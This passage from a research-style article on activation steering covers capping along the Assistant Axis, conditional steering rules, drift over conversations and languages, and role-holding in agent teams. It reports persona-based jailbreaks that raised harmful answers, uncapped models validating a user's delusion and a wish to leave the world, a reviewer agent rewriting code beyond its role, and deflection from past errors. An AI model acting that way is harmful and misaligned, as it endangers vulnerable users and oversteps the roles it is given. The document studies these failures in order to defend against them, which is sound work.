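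They then paired different models and measured how far each one moved towards its partner. Suppose model A's debates with itself end at (0, 0) and model B's end at (10, 0). If A ends at (3, 8) when it debates B, it has moved 0.3 of the way towards B, and sideways by 0.8 of the distance between (0, 0) and (10, 0). Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 0.27 of the way towards its partners on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Random variation in A's endings pushes the measured movement towards B above zero even if B has no influence, so the differences between models are more informative than the individual values. Every model moved further sideways than towards its partner, so the pairs were not simply converging on a point between their usual endings.

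The changes were also visible in the text. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself more than any other model, and its partners began to do so too. A simulated researcher's character could therefore depend on which model plays her collaborator. Choosing a collaborator that resists influence would not necessarily help, since it may influence her instead.

Anthropic found the best-known attractor in 2025 in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, as Ko and Geiping recount. More than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge assigned self-conversations to six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and compression into symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached these two phases in the first half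 of the conversation and stayed in them.

An emulated researcher who works alone reads mostly her own earlier output, which is more like a conversation between copies than a chat with a user. But none of these experiments involved research, where a failed test or an unexpected result might keep returning the text to concrete matters. Given the attractor results, long stretches of reflection without outside input look riskier than long stretches of experiments.

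### When activations and text disagree

Lu and colleagues' curves come from activations, while Ding, Ko, Luo and their co-authors measured text. The two measures can move together, but Ding and colleagues also found a case where they did not. Partway through a coding session with Qwen 3 32B, they calculated how far the model's projection on the Assistant Axis had fallen compared with a fresh chat. They then added 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times that difference back to its activations. The projection recovered, but the judge's score for Assistant-like answers fell by 0.24 points.

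This was a small test. Ding and colleagues steered only one layer and did not check whether the steered text was still fluent, whereas Lu and colleagues had to intervene at several layers at once to get useful effects. The changed manner may also depend on directions other than the Assistant Axis. Either way, someone who watched only the projection would have concluded that the Assistant was back, when the model's answers had become less like the Assistant's.

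What a direction represents can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They included examples in which the model was told to answer everything wrongly, so that the direction would track truth and not just the expected reply. For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score from the true answer's, so a positive difference meant that the direction still worked.

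They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to Gemma and asked the questions again. The direction still worked for basic science questions. It reversed for questions about the conversation's subject, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, so answers that had scored as false now scored as true. This happened even though Gemma had not written the conversation. A science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect, which fits the idea that the model was taking on a role.

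Lampinen and colleagues studied truth and ethics, not the Assistant Axis, so their results do not show that the axis reverses in the same way. But Lu and colleagues derived the axis from answers to single questions, and its meaning might change deep into a long conversation about AI, such as an alignment researcher's work would involve. A fall in the projection onto the axis could then come from a change in the character or in what the axis measures.

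Text can also mislead, since a model can write fluently *about* a character without speaking *as* it. Fraile Navarro uses this distinction to explain how an agent could know all about Paul and still treat him as someone else. A judge who looks only for the researcher's ideas might miss a switch from speaking as her to writing about her, and a projection onto her traits might miss it too. Asking "who is speaking?" would detect the switch, but would not show whether she still judges experiments the same way.

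Ding and colleagues' method of questioning copies suits an emulated researcher well. Her team could regularly put the same questions to copies of her run, compare the answers with ones the real researcher had given, and record the projections at the same time. Keeping the questions fixed matters because a projection depends so much on the latest request that an afternoon of debugging could otherwise look like a change of character.

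## Rules for pushing activations back into range

Once the projection shows that a character has slipped, an operator has to choose which activations to change and by how much. The simplest rule shifts every token's activation by the same amount. Other rules shift a token's activation only when its projection is too low.

Suppose a unit vector v tracks how much the text resembles the target character, and the activations h at three tokens in a reply have projections ⟨h,v⟩ onto v of 2, 4 and 8. Only the token at 8 is in character. Each rule below moves h along v.

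### Four rules applied to three tokens

*Constant addition* adds c units of the direction to every token:

h ← h + c · v

With c = 4, the projections become 6, 8 and 12. This brings the two low tokens back into range, but it also moves the token that needed no correction, perhaps to a value that text in character never reaches without steering.

Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, moves only the tokens below a cap τ:

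h ← h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum here. Suppose τ is 6. For the token at 2, ⟨h,v⟩ − τ is −4. The smaller of −4 and 0 is −4, and subtracting −4 units of v raises the token to 6. The token at 4 gains 2 units and also ends at 6. For the token at 8, the difference is +2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and the token stays at 8.

The formula is correct only if v has length 1. The raw persona vector (3, 4) from the sarcasm example has length 5, so using it would change the dot product by 25 times the intended amount.

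Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, add two rules that use a decision boundary m between activations in character and activations out of character. *Steering to a target projection* moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target s:

if ⟨h,v⟩ < m: h ← h + (s − ⟨h,v⟩) · v

With a boundary of 5 and a target of 8, the tokens at 2 and 4 move to 8. The third token is already at 8, so all three end at 8.

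*Mirroring* reflects each token below the boundary to the other side of it:

if ⟨h,v⟩ < m: h ← h + 2α(m − ⟨h,v⟩) · v

A full reflection uses a strength α of 1. With the boundary at 5, the token at 2 moves from 3 units below the boundary to 3 units above it, at 8. The token at 4 moves to 6, and the token at 8 stays where it is.

| Rule | Settings | Token at 2 | Token at 4 | Token at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
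| Constant addition | push 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Activation capping | cap 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Target projection | boundary 5, target 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Full mirroring | boundary 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

The three conditional rules differ in how far past the boundary they push a token. Capping moves each low token exactly to the boundary. Steering to a target projection does the same when the target equals the boundary, as does mirroring when α = ½.

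That choice affects how smoothly the rules work. Under target projection, a token at 4.9 jumps to 8 while a token at 5.1 doesn't move, so a difference of 0.2 becomes 2.9. Capping and mirroring have no such jump, because a token just below the threshold hardly moves. But mirroring handles outliers badly. A token at −10 would land at 20, further from the boundary than anything else in the reply, while capping would leave it at 6.

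The rules also differ in how they affect the gaps between slipped tokens' projections onto v. Constant addition preserves the gaps, capping and target projection erase them, and mirroring reverses the tokens' order. Nobody has shown that these effects matter to a reader, but some of the variation in projection comes from the words themselves, so a rule that removes it may make the prose less varied.

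### Sparing the tokens already in character

A conditional rule leaves a token alone when its projection is high because a correction there can only do harm. The token already resembles the target character, and pushing it further moves its activation towards values that the later layers seldom received in training. Lu and colleagues saw the output degrade when they pushed hard enough in one direction. Herbster and colleagues found that constant addition matched the conditional rules at its best setting, but got sharply worse after small changes in layer or strength. The conditional rules worked across a wider range of settings, which matters to a team that cannot test every setting.

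This reasoning depends on the threshold being in the right place. Herbster and colleagues set theirs with logistic regression, which finds the direction and cutoff that best separate two groups of examples. For honesty, they wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each one under two nearly identical system prompts, one ending with an instruction to report truthfully and the other with one to deflect. Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each answer and fitted the regression to the averages.

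The boundary is the projection at which the classifier gives an answer a 50% chance of being honest. The target is the mean projection of the honest answers plus α standard deviations. If honest answers averaged 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and dishonest answers averaged 3 with the same spread, the boundary would be about 5, and α = 1 would put the target at 8. The classifier uses only averages over whole answers, but the steering acts on single tokens, whose projections vary more. Herbster and colleagues checked that honest and dishonest text remained separate at the token level.

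They then gave Llama 3.3 70B new scenarios, told it to deflect, and steered it at a single layer. At the best layers, around the 26th of 80, all three rules raised an LLM judge's honesty ratings to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. The choice of rule made little difference to whether steering worked for single replies. The rules differed more in their effects on capability and on repetition over many turns.

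Herbster and colleagues also found that the threshold was in the wrong place for Llama. The model's activations on ordinary test questions, which have nothing to do with honesty, fell around or below the honesty boundary, so the conditional rules steered neutral text as if it were dishonest. How far a rule pushes these tokens matters a lot. In the worked example, mirroring would move a neutral token from 4.8 to 5.2, while target projection would move it to 8. Herbster and colleagues attribute Llama's loss of capability under target projection to these neutral tokens.

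A token's projection can be low because the token is out of character, or just because the examples used to set the threshold didn't include that kind of text. A reply by an emulated researcher might contain an equation, an error message and a sentence of argument. A team would have to check what projections each kind of text produces when the researcher is in character before relying on one threshold for all of them.

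Some traits can also go too far in the other direction. A second cap handles this by limiting the projection from above:

h ← h − v · max(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

With a floor of 6 and a ceiling of 7, the three tokens end at 6, 6 and 7. Any token already within that range is unchanged. Lu and colleagues mention this version in a footnote but tested only the floor. A floor alone suits the Assistant, which lies at one end of the Assistant Axis, but a researcher who should be blunt without being rude would need both limits. The range also has to be wide enough for her ordinary variation. If the floor and the ceiling were both 6, every token would have the same projection, whether she was objecting to a claim or listing her data.

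### Calibrating the cap

Lu and colleagues developed capping after trying constant addition against *persona-based jailbreaks*, prompts that tell a model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. They sampled 1,100 combinations of an attack prompt and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the attacks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked without the role. DeepSeek V3 judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

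Adding the Assistant Axis at a middle layer made harmful answers much less common. Refusals rose only slightly in some models, because the steered models usually still answered but gave different advice. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism and cyber attacks before steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators afterward.

In another example, a model playing a stubborn scientist had to design an experiment that would confirm his hypothesis, and it offered to cherry-pick the participants. With steering, it described an orderly procedure and didn't mention rigging the results. The design was still biased, because the model gave its goal as proving the hypothesis.

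Lu and colleagues replaced this constant push with a cap and had to choose how high to set it. They took the 912,000 answers they had generated to map the space of characters, which included the models' default replies and their replies in other roles, and projected them onto the Assistant Axis. They then tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as caps. The 25th gave the best combination of fewer harmful answers and preserved capability. It was also close to the default Assistant's average projection.

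The percentiles probably count down from the Assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues call a cap at the 1st percentile stricter than one at the 25th. If they counted up from the other end, the 1st percentile would be the looser cap, because a floor under the lowest 1% of answers would rarely act. Anyone reproducing the method should check this, because counting from the wrong end would make the cap much weaker.

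A cap at the Assistant's average leaves only tokens above that average unchanged, so it also adjusts some that are already in character. If the tokens of ordinary Assistant replies scatter evenly around the average, about half of them fall below the cap and are moved up. Most of these corrections would be small, and they did not noticeably hurt the models on benchmarks. A lower cap would change fewer of these tokens but also catch fewer lapses.

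Lu and colleagues also had to choose which layers to cap. They computed a separate axis and cap for every layer and tried blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths. The blocks were 4, 8 or 16 layers wide in Qwen and 8, 16 or 24 in Llama. Capping worked best in the later part of both networks, at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

Capping a single layer had little useful effect, probably because later layers can undo the correction. Suppose one layer's cap lifts a token from 4 to the threshold of 6, and the next layer brings it back down to 4.5. A second cap would lift it to 6 again. Herbster and colleagues got results from a single layer, but their rules can push tokens well past the threshold, so later layers can pull them back further before they fall below it.

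With these settings, capping cut harmful answers to the attack prompts by nearly 60%. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the work for general readers, gives the reduction as roughly 50%. If a model gave harmful answers 65% to 88% of the time before capping, even a 60% cut would leave the rate at 26% to 35%, still far above the rate for the same questions without a role. A determined attacker would need only a few more attempts to get a harmful answer.

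### The benchmarks

Lu and colleagues measured capability on four tests, with the caps active at every token:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following precise instructions
- MMLU Pro, a sample of 1,400 questions on general knowledge
- GSM8K, a sample of 1,000 problems in school mathematics
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence

The four benchmarks included EQ-Bench because of a suspicion that capping might weaken a model's softer skills. Scores on all four stayed about the same, and a few settings raised some of them slightly. By this measure, capping seems to cause almost no loss of ability.

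The test was easier than it looks, however, because mathematics problems and precise instructions keep a model close to the Assistant even without caps. The caps therefore mostly made small corrections. The benchmarks never require a model to solve a hard problem while playing a character far from the Assistant, where the caps would change the activations most. They could also have missed small losses, because chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point on 1,000 problems with 90% of the answers correct.

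Lu and colleagues also ranked the settings by the sum of the changes across the four tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They picked the best settings from many using the same attack prompts and benchmarks on which they reported the results, which usually makes the chosen settings look slightly better than they are. With 1,100 prompts, the effect on the 60% figure should be small, but testing the chosen settings on new attacks would have shown how large it is.

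The choice of direction matters for capping. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first principal component of their role vectors, which had worked as well as the Assistant Axis in constant steering. Capping along it reduced harmful answers less in both Qwen and Llama. Directions that work equally well when pushing every token may differ in capping because the projection also determines which tokens to push. They ran this comparison with different software, which by itself lowered benchmark scores by 2% to 3%, so the sizes of the capability losses are hard to compare.

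### Replaying conversations that went wrong

To test the caps against gradual drift, Lu and colleagues took conversations in which a model had drifted and resent the user messages with the caps applied throughout. Jailbreaks don't test this because they change a character immediately.

In one conversation, a user became convinced they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another conversation, Qwen promised an isolated user that it would be with them forever when uncapped, but with capping it suggested contact with other people while still being supportive. Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind when uncapped, but with capping it treated the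 message as a sign of serious distress.

The user in a replay cannot react to these changes. Each user message responds to what the uncapped model said, so the user keeps escalating whatever the capped model replies. A real person might have calmed down after a more careful answer, or tried harder to get the old companion back. Lu and colleagues found that the mismatch did not disrupt the conversations much. They also used these conversations to check their chosen settings, so the replays are more an illustration of the method than an independent test of it.

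### Where the calibration stops working

Lu and colleagues worked in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used the same procedure to compute a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. They used 30 of the original roles and 50 of the questions, which they had GPT-5.6 Sol translate. This smaller sample was enough in English, where the resulting axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one.

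The cosine between the English axis and the axes for the other 30 languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The Spanish axis is about 24 degrees from the English one, and the Swahili axis about 68 degrees. Two independent runs in English had a cosine of 0.969 and two in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886, so noise explains only a small part of the difference. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. The average cosine was 0.846 for languages with a large share of web pages, 0.777 for a medium share and 0.577 for a small share.

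Some of this spread depends on the procedure. Yoo and colleagues also used Chen and colleagues' method to build a persona vector for the Assistant, contrasting the Assistant with five roles at the far end of the axis. The average cosines with the English vector were higher, at 0.918, 0.860 and 0.713 for the same three groups. The groups ranked in the same order, but a team working in several languages might get a more consistent direction with this method.

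The cap's threshold transferred less well to other languages. For layers 46 to 53, Yoo and colleagues projected the default Assistant's average activation in each language onto the English axis and compared it with the English cap. The average was above the cap in English but below it in all 30 other languages, generally by the most in languages with little text on the web.

In those languages, capping would lose its main advantage. Suppose the English cap is 6 and the Assistant's ordinary replies in Swahili have projections around 3. Capping would then raise the projection of nearly every token by about 3 units, even in good replies. The rule, though still conditional, would behave much like constant addition.

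It is unknown whether this would do any damage, because Yoo and colleagues did not test capping in the other languages. They did test constant addition in nine languages, using 315 harmful requests in each and a prompt telling the model to play an amoral chatbot. Pushing towards the Assistant reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% without steering to 22.9% at the strongest setting. Where using a language's own axis instead of the English one made a statistically reliable difference, it was only about two percentage points. The extra lift from an English cap might therefore make replies in some languages safer, though any loss of quality has not been measured.

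So the English direction seems useful well beyond English, but the English threshold does not. Similarly, Herbster and colleagues' honesty boundary misjudged ordinary questions, but their honesty direction still worked after further training had changed the model. They took a direction from the standard Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to a copy that fine-tuning on risky financial data had made less honest in general. On MASK, an honesty benchmark, the copy scored 46.2%, compared with 56.3% for the original. Steering raised the copy's score to 79.4% with target projection and 74.6% with mirroring.

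If this holds more widely, a team that moves to a new language or type of text could keep its direction for a while but should measure the threshold again. That takes only a set of in-character answers and a set of out-of-character ones, with no change to the model. But it may be harder where the model plays roles poorly. In the languages with the least text on the web, Qwen fully took on the assigned role in only 37.9% of its answers, compared with 82.4% in the languages with the most.

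Chinese is an exception to the pattern. Although it has plenty of text on the web, its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of any language in its group. Yet its default Assistant was the closest to the English Assistant's position along the English axis. A language can therefore look well calibrated by its position along an axis that describes its Assistant poorly. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may include a rule-following component that the English one lacks, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese, but they could not test this without the training data.

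No native speakers checked the translations used in this comparison, and the LLM judge may be less reliable in some languages than in others. Yoo and colleagues found the same broad trends in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B, but they ran the steering tests only on Qwen.

Like all activation steering, these rules need access to a model's internals. They have also been tested on only a narrow range of models in published work. Lu and colleagues report capping results for Qwen and Llama only, and Herbster and colleagues used the same Llama model and the newer Qwen3.6-27B. The models in Lu and colleagues' study were all *dense*, meaning every token passes through the whole network. Many larger models are *mixtures of experts*, in which different tokens pass through different parts, and neither group tried capping on one.

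Lu and colleagues also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. A model emulating a researcher would probably do much of its work in that mode. Typical projections may differ between its reasoning and its answers, as they do between Swahili and English replies, so a cap calibrated on answers alone could be too high or too low for most of the tokens it writes.

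## Holding a character other than the Assistant

Activation capping along the Assistant Axis keeps a model close to the Assistant. Applying it to an emulated researcher would make her less like herself. Suppose the default Assistant is at (7, 5) on the graph paper, as before, and the researcher's answers average (5.5, 3), 2.5 units away. The axis points in the direction (0.8, 0.6), so her projection onto it is 6.2 and the Assistant's is 8.6. A cap at the Assistant's value adds 2.4 units along the axis and moves her to (7.42, 4.44), only 0.7 units from the Assistant.

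A floor and a ceiling on her projection, set around 6.2, would keep her from sliding towards the mystics or into the Assistant. They would not distinguish her from a colleague whose answers average (4, 5), because his projection is also 6.2. He is 2.5 units away from her.

Steering along a direction can correct only the differences that the direction captures. Researchers compute the direction by subtracting the activations for one group of answers from those for another, so their choice of groups determines where steering moves the model.

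### Pushing away from the Assistant

The simplest way to keep a character from becoming the Assistant is to steer away from the Assistant end of the same axis. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50 roles that lie near that end in all three of their models, including researcher, debugger and lawyer. They wrote four system prompts for each role and asked five questions, for 1,000 combinations in total: who the model was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model and whether it was role-playing. An LLM judge classified the speaker in each answer as the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character with a name like "AccountBot", or a mystic.

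The other roles followed the same pattern as the economist. After a moderate push away from the Assistant, Qwen, prompted to be a debugger, produced a character named Alex Carter who claimed over a decade of experience. Qwen tended to produce human characters and Gemma tended to produce nonhuman ones. Llama shifted away from the Assistant most readily and produced both kinds about equally often. With a stronger push, Qwen's debugger became C-17, a character who prays to the god of the code, and Gemma, prompted to be a statistician, wrote about the sweet nectar of a bell curve.

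The mystics are a predictable result of steering away from the Assistant, which adds the traits that bards, ghosts and other role-played characters share. Those traits include having a past and speaking theatrically, but they have nothing to do with debugging. The test's questions were only about identity, so the results don't show whether Alex Carter finds bugs differently from Qwen. An emulated researcher has a real past, so an invented one would be a defect.

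A generic researcher is probably so close to the Assistant on this axis because both explain, weigh evidence and avoid theatrics, and the axis mostly measures how far a character departs from that manner.

Contrasting the Assistant with one particular kind of speaker might avoid producing mystical characters. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* for simulated users, which developers use to test AI agents without recruiting people. Simulated users are too helpful. They write long, orderly requests and keep cooperating with a failing agent when a real person would have given up.

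Jeong and colleagues sampled 720 real conversations between users and chatbots, balanced across 24 types. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each conversation twice, once as the user and once as the assistant, and recorded the activation at the first token of each reflection. Subtracting the average for the assistant from the average for the user gave a *user direction*. (They call it a role vector, but it is a difference between two averages, unlike the role vectors in Lu and colleagues' map.)

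Steering along the user direction changed the model's style. Jeong and colleagues asked the model to write requests for 100 tasks, and an LLM judge scored how much each resembled a real user's request, from 1 to 5. The average was 1.51 without steering. Adding the user direction at layer 11, at 30% of the activation's length, raised it to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. When the task was to ask for help with flat-pack furniture, the model steered towards the user wrote two short sentences, while the model steered towards the assistant wrote a project plan.

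The gains were much smaller in whole conversations. Jeong and colleagues had the model play a struggling student in maths tutoring sessions and compared each session with one by a real student. Similarity rose from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. All of the improvement was in writing style, while the score for how the student worked through problems stayed at 3.13. The steered student behaved more like a caricature in some ways and more like a real student in others:

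| Share of messages showing | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Steering also made individual students less distinct. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, the strongest steering lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. An LLM judge compared conversations at four steering strengths, including zero, for how distinctly they showed features of the student's profile. The unsteered conversation came first most often, and the most strongly steered one came last most often.

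The user direction comes from hundreds of different people, so it represents what users have in common, and steering strongly along it removes what is particular to one of them. Unsteered conversations showed a hint of the same effect. Prompts with a detailed description of one user's writing had slightly lower projections onto the user direction (−1.80) than prompts with only a task (−1.69). Steering along a direction for "researchers in general" would probably also remove what is particular to an emulated researcher.

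Moving away from the Assistant can make an emulated researcher less accommodating, which would be useful, but it can also remove qualities the researcher needs, such as rationality. Jeong and colleagues compared the user direction with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants, and it most opposed those for accommodating, rational and cooperative. The cosine similarities were small, and most of the results come from one small model.

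### What a role-played character keeps from the Assistant

A single direction cannot show which parts of the Assistant remain when a model plays someone else. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary direction, together with how strongly it is active, is a *feature*, and many features correspond to something people can name.

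Danilov and colleagues generated 42,500 short texts with Gemma 3 4B, most of them replies to emotional messages. The model answered as the Assistant in some and wrote a story with characters in others. In the rest, it played Jamy, a janitor in a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or a dog named Poppy. The researchers recorded the features active between turns and at the words "you" and "I", then kept those that appeared consistently, differed between settings and had a clear effect when used for steering. This left 108 features at layer 9 of 34, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

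At these three layers, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the role-played characters, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories. One of the shared features, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant, the janitor, the teacher, the robot and the dog alike. Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played characters keep a core of the Assistant that story characters lack. They report that the main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

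The comparison with stories is less clean than it looks from the numbers, because a story has no user to comfort or help. Some of the Assistant's features would therefore rarely appear in one, even if the characters were otherwise similar. The overlap between the Assistant and the role-played characters doesn't have this problem, because both were replying to a user. That overlap suggests that a prompt such as "You are Jane" leaves many of the Assistant's habits in place. Adding a researcher's traits to Jane would not remove a habit of validating whoever is talking to her.

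Two features at layer 9 seem to separate speaking as a character from describing one, a difference that Danilov and colleagues call *Immersive Simulation Mode*. One was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's samples, but in every story and in at least 97.5% of the samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog. When the researchers suppressed both features, the text read as if the Assistant were trying to portray a character.

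The exception was Jane, for whom the feature was active in only 45% of samples. At the two later layers, she also shared about twice as many tone and subject-matter features with the Assistant as chance would predict, more than any other character. A researcher is probably more like an English teacher than a dog, so a model asked to play a researcher may often only describe her. Amplifying the immersive features is not an obvious remedy, because it also makes the prose more literary.

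A team could try having the model continue the researcher's notebook instead of answering a user as her. That might avoid some of the Assistant's habits, but this is a guess, because Danilov and colleagues tested only fiction.

The study also hints at which layers to steer. The number of features for particular subjects, such as teaching or dogs, rose from 2 at layer 9 to 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22, while the number shared by the Assistant and all four characters fell from 24 to 9. A direction meant to separate two similar characters may therefore work better in later layers than one that only separates a character from the Assistant.

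### Contrasts closer to the task

Teams of agents are a more practical test of holding a role, because each agent has a job that the Assistant's general helpfulness can disrupt. In ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, one agent writes code and another reviews it. The reviewer is supposed to comment on the code but often rewrites it. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this overstepping and corrects it with *dynamic role activation steering*.

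The method uses one direction to steer and another to decide when steering is needed. To get the first, Yang and colleagues gave a model the same task with and without the role's instructions, recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences. For the second, they collected work in which agents stayed in their roles and work in which they overstepped, and trained a linear classifier to estimate the probability p of overstepping from an activation. At every token, the method then applies

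h ← h + α · p · v

where v is the average difference made by the role's instructions and α sets the maximum strength. For Qwen 2.5 7B, α was 1.2. If the classifier puts the probability of overstepping at 0.1, the method adds 0.12 times v, which does very little. At 0.9, it adds 1.08 times v, slightly more than the average effect of the instructions themselves.

Capping uses one direction both to detect a lapse and to correct it, so if that direction detects lapses poorly, capping corrects the wrong tokens. With separate directions for detection and correction, a team can improve detection without changing the direction of steering.

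Yang and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 software tasks, after building the vectors and training the classifiers on a different set. In ChatDev with Qwen, the method reduced the share of tasks in which any agent overstepped from 42.67% to 7.75%. Adding examples of good and bad behaviour to the prompt reduced it only to 25.92%, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced it to 11.50%. The method also cut task time by about 38% and raised the finished software's quality score from 0.755 to 0.838. That score averages how complete the software was, how well it ran and how closely it matched the request. GPT-4o judged the overstepping and agreed with manual labels in at least 96% of cases for each role.

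Constant steering along the same vectors reduced overstepping further, to 5.92%, but software quality was lower, at 0.821, and the agents sometimes wrote meaningless text. So it was better not to steer the agents while they were doing their jobs.

These roles separate jobs rather than describe personalities, and it is easier to check whether a model followed "do not write the code" than "judge this experiment as she would". The steering vector is also limited because it is computed by subtracting activations on prompts without the instructions from activations on prompts with them. It captures what the instructions do, so steering can strengthen a written description but cannot supply anything missing from it. To emulate a researcher, a team would also need examples of lapses to train the classifier, though a few long unsteered runs should produce plenty.

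A description is also less effective when the character's views are unusual for that type of person. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) studied such characters, including a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the power grid. Models tend to answer as a typical activist would. Simulations of many researchers worth emulating would have the same problem, since those researchers are valuable partly for views that others in their field don't hold.

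The method trains the model's inputs and some added weights, so it is not activation steering in the narrow sense. The model receives the character's backstory both as ordinary text and as a numerical summary converted into a few artificial tokens that correspond to no words. Training first pulls the model's internal state towards the person's true answer to a question and away from the other options, then adjusts the artificial tokens so that the model writes that answer. These two steps alternate over several turns of dialogue. A final stage adapts the model to the task with LoRA.

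Chu and colleagues tested this on real respondents to a US opinion survey, none of whom had appeared in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B chose the respondent's actual answer 28.8% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 40.7% of the time with their method. Most of the improvement came from contrasting true and false answers. Averaged over the seven topics, accuracy was about 27% without that step and about 28% with LoRA alone, neither better than prompting.

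The gains were uneven. Llama improved from 13.8% to 48.4% on politics but fell slightly on religion, from 19.2% to 18.5%. All three models that Chu and colleagues tested scored exactly 13.8% on politics with an ordinary prompt, which suggests that each gave the same answers for nearly every respondent, whatever the backstory. Some of Llama's improvement could therefore come from switching to more common answers rather than from representing individuals better.

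For more conventional characters, the full method had less of an advantage over LoRA alone. On 400 characters from PersonaChat, a dialogue dataset, LoRA alone was 99.9% accurate and the full method was 97.6% accurate. The full method made characters more distinct from each other (0.989 against 0.931), but it also exaggerated stereotypes more (0.862 against 0.725). As with the simulated students, some of the added distinctness may have been caricature.

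### Building a direction for a chosen character

The results of these studies suggest a procedure for holding a particular character, but none of the studies tests the whole procedure.

The first step is to collect answers that are in character. A team could write questions from the researcher's own work, such as whether a result is convincing or which experiment to run next, and have the model answer with a description of her and samples of her writing in the prompt. They would keep only the answers that match her decisions, because a judge that scores tone would select answers that merely sound like her, as happened with Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector.

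Next, the team would put the same questions to the default Assistant and to the model playing other researchers in her field, and subtract each group's average activation from hers. On the graph paper, subtracting the Assistant at (7, 5) from the researcher at (5.5, 3) gives the direction (−0.6, −0.8). Along it, she is 2.5 units from the Assistant but only 0.7 from her colleague at (4, 5), so steering with this direction alone would keep her from becoming the Assistant but do little to stop her from becoming the colleague.

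Subtracting the colleague instead gives (0.6, −0.8). Distances along this direction are reversed, with the character 2.5 units from the colleague but only 0.7 from the Assistant, so holding the character takes both contrasts. The contrast with the colleague is also harder to measure, because two researchers in one field may differ so little in a model's activations that the subtraction gives mostly noise. The team should check that two halves of the data give similar directions.

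The last step is to set a floor and a ceiling along each direction. The team could take in-character answers not used to build the directions, project their tokens onto each direction, and use the 5th and 95th percentiles as the limits. About 90% of her ordinary tokens would then stay unchanged along each direction. The sample should include every kind of text she writes.

Steering needs to outperform a good prompt alone. In Jeong and colleagues' tutoring sessions, a prompt with a detailed profile, the length of the real student's messages, and an instruction to reason first scored 3.50 for similarity, while steering without a profile scored 2.73. A fair test would give the steered and unsteered versions of the researcher the same prompt, ask them questions that are new to them but that she has already answered, and count how often each reaches her decision.

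## Whether steering keeps working over many turns

Most tests of steering cover a single reply, but an emulated researcher who works for a day produces thousands. The push along the persona direction can stay constant all day while the text the model reads keeps growing, and much of that text may pull the model towards a different character.

### A constant push against a growing context

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this contest with Bayes' rule. In their account, a model starts with a prior belief about which character to write, and everything in its context that fits one character better than another is evidence. Steering changes the prior, while the context adds evidence. They express the belief in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the character's probability divided by the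 probability of the alternative. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, +2 means 88% and −2 means 12%. Their equation is

log-odds of the character = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here, m is the steering strength, a is the effect of each unit of steering, and b is the log-odds without steering or context. N is the number of examples in the context. The constant γ sets how much evidence they provide, and α sets how quickly the evidence from each additional example shrinks. Context that shows a different character would make γ negative.

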